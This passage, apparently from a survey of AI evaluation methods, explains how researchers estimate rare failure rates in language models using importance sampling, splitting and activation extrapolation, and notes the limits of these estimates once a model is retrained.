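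Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, show that estimates can be too low when the definition of failure is broadened after the proposal is built. They built proposals for very toxic stories, then used the same samples to estimate the probability of a broader category that included milder ones. The true probability was about 0.00029, and the two proposal methods gave estimates about 60% too low. An ideal proposal for the original category would never produce the newly included stories, so no weight could correct for their absence.

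The paper's own method samples only from the original model. It pauses the model partway through writing and groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies texts in the groups that seem more likely to fail and divides each text's weight among its copies. The estimate is unbiased regardless of how the method forms the groups. On the broader category, the better versions gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value.

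The advantage is less clear when the definition stays the same. For a toxic story with a probability of about 0.00001, the best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling, and a version that grouped texts only by how toxic they already were needed more. In tests on three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the method was more accurate than Angell and colleagues' method. But the probabilities there ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, and ordinary sampling with the same budget would have been about as accurate as either.

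This approach, called splitting, can be very efficient for rarer events. A probability of 10^−9 is the product of nine probabilities of 0.1. A method that draws 1,000 independent samples at each of nine stages, or 9,000 in total, estimates this product with a relative error of about 28%. Ordinary sampling would need about 12 billion samples for the same error. However, it is hard to find intermediate stages that lead to failure and to draw independent samples from each.

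Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to the internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output) of small language models. They do this because methods that search for inputs often find no failures for the rarest events and return an estimate of zero. Their approach requires an additional assumption about how the activations are distributed, which can bias the result.

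They also show that the best estimator depends on how bad underestimates are compared with overestimates. Their method often did best when the two were about equally bad, but an older method could do better when underestimates were much worse, because it tended to overestimate.

That older method comes from Wu and Hilton, who studied outputs with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 in language models with one to four layers. Each method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, and the reference values came from about 4.3 billion runs. Searching for inputs that caused the rare output worked best. Extrapolating from the activations seen on ordinary inputs was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling.

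Wu and Hilton see promise in extrapolation because some failures may be impossible to find by searching. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Researchers can also develop these methods on harmless behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The researchers multiplied each story's probability by a factor exponential in its readability score, and combined samples drawn at several strengths of this factor. The score is a simple formula, so the experiment tests the sampling method without adding errors from a judge.

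### When the model changes after the test

All of these methods estimate the failure rate of a fixed model, and none of them bounds the failure rate of a model that has not been trained yet.

Comparing a few finished models requires a somewhat larger test than evaluating one. For 50 versions of an agent, the union bound replaces log(1/δ) with log(50/δ), which is an increase from 3.0 to 6.9 at δ = 0.05. A test with no failures therefore has to be about 2.3 times as large to give the same guarantee for every version. Uesato and colleagues used their estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid, and the version they picked was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing.

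Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to minimize an importance-sampling estimate of its failure rate amounts to adversarial training, because only the failures in the sample contribute to the estimate. Once the model handles those cases correctly, the estimate is zero, whatever the true failure rate is. Developers then need a fresh sample to test the new model. They may also need a new proposal distribution, since the old one favours failures that training has removed.
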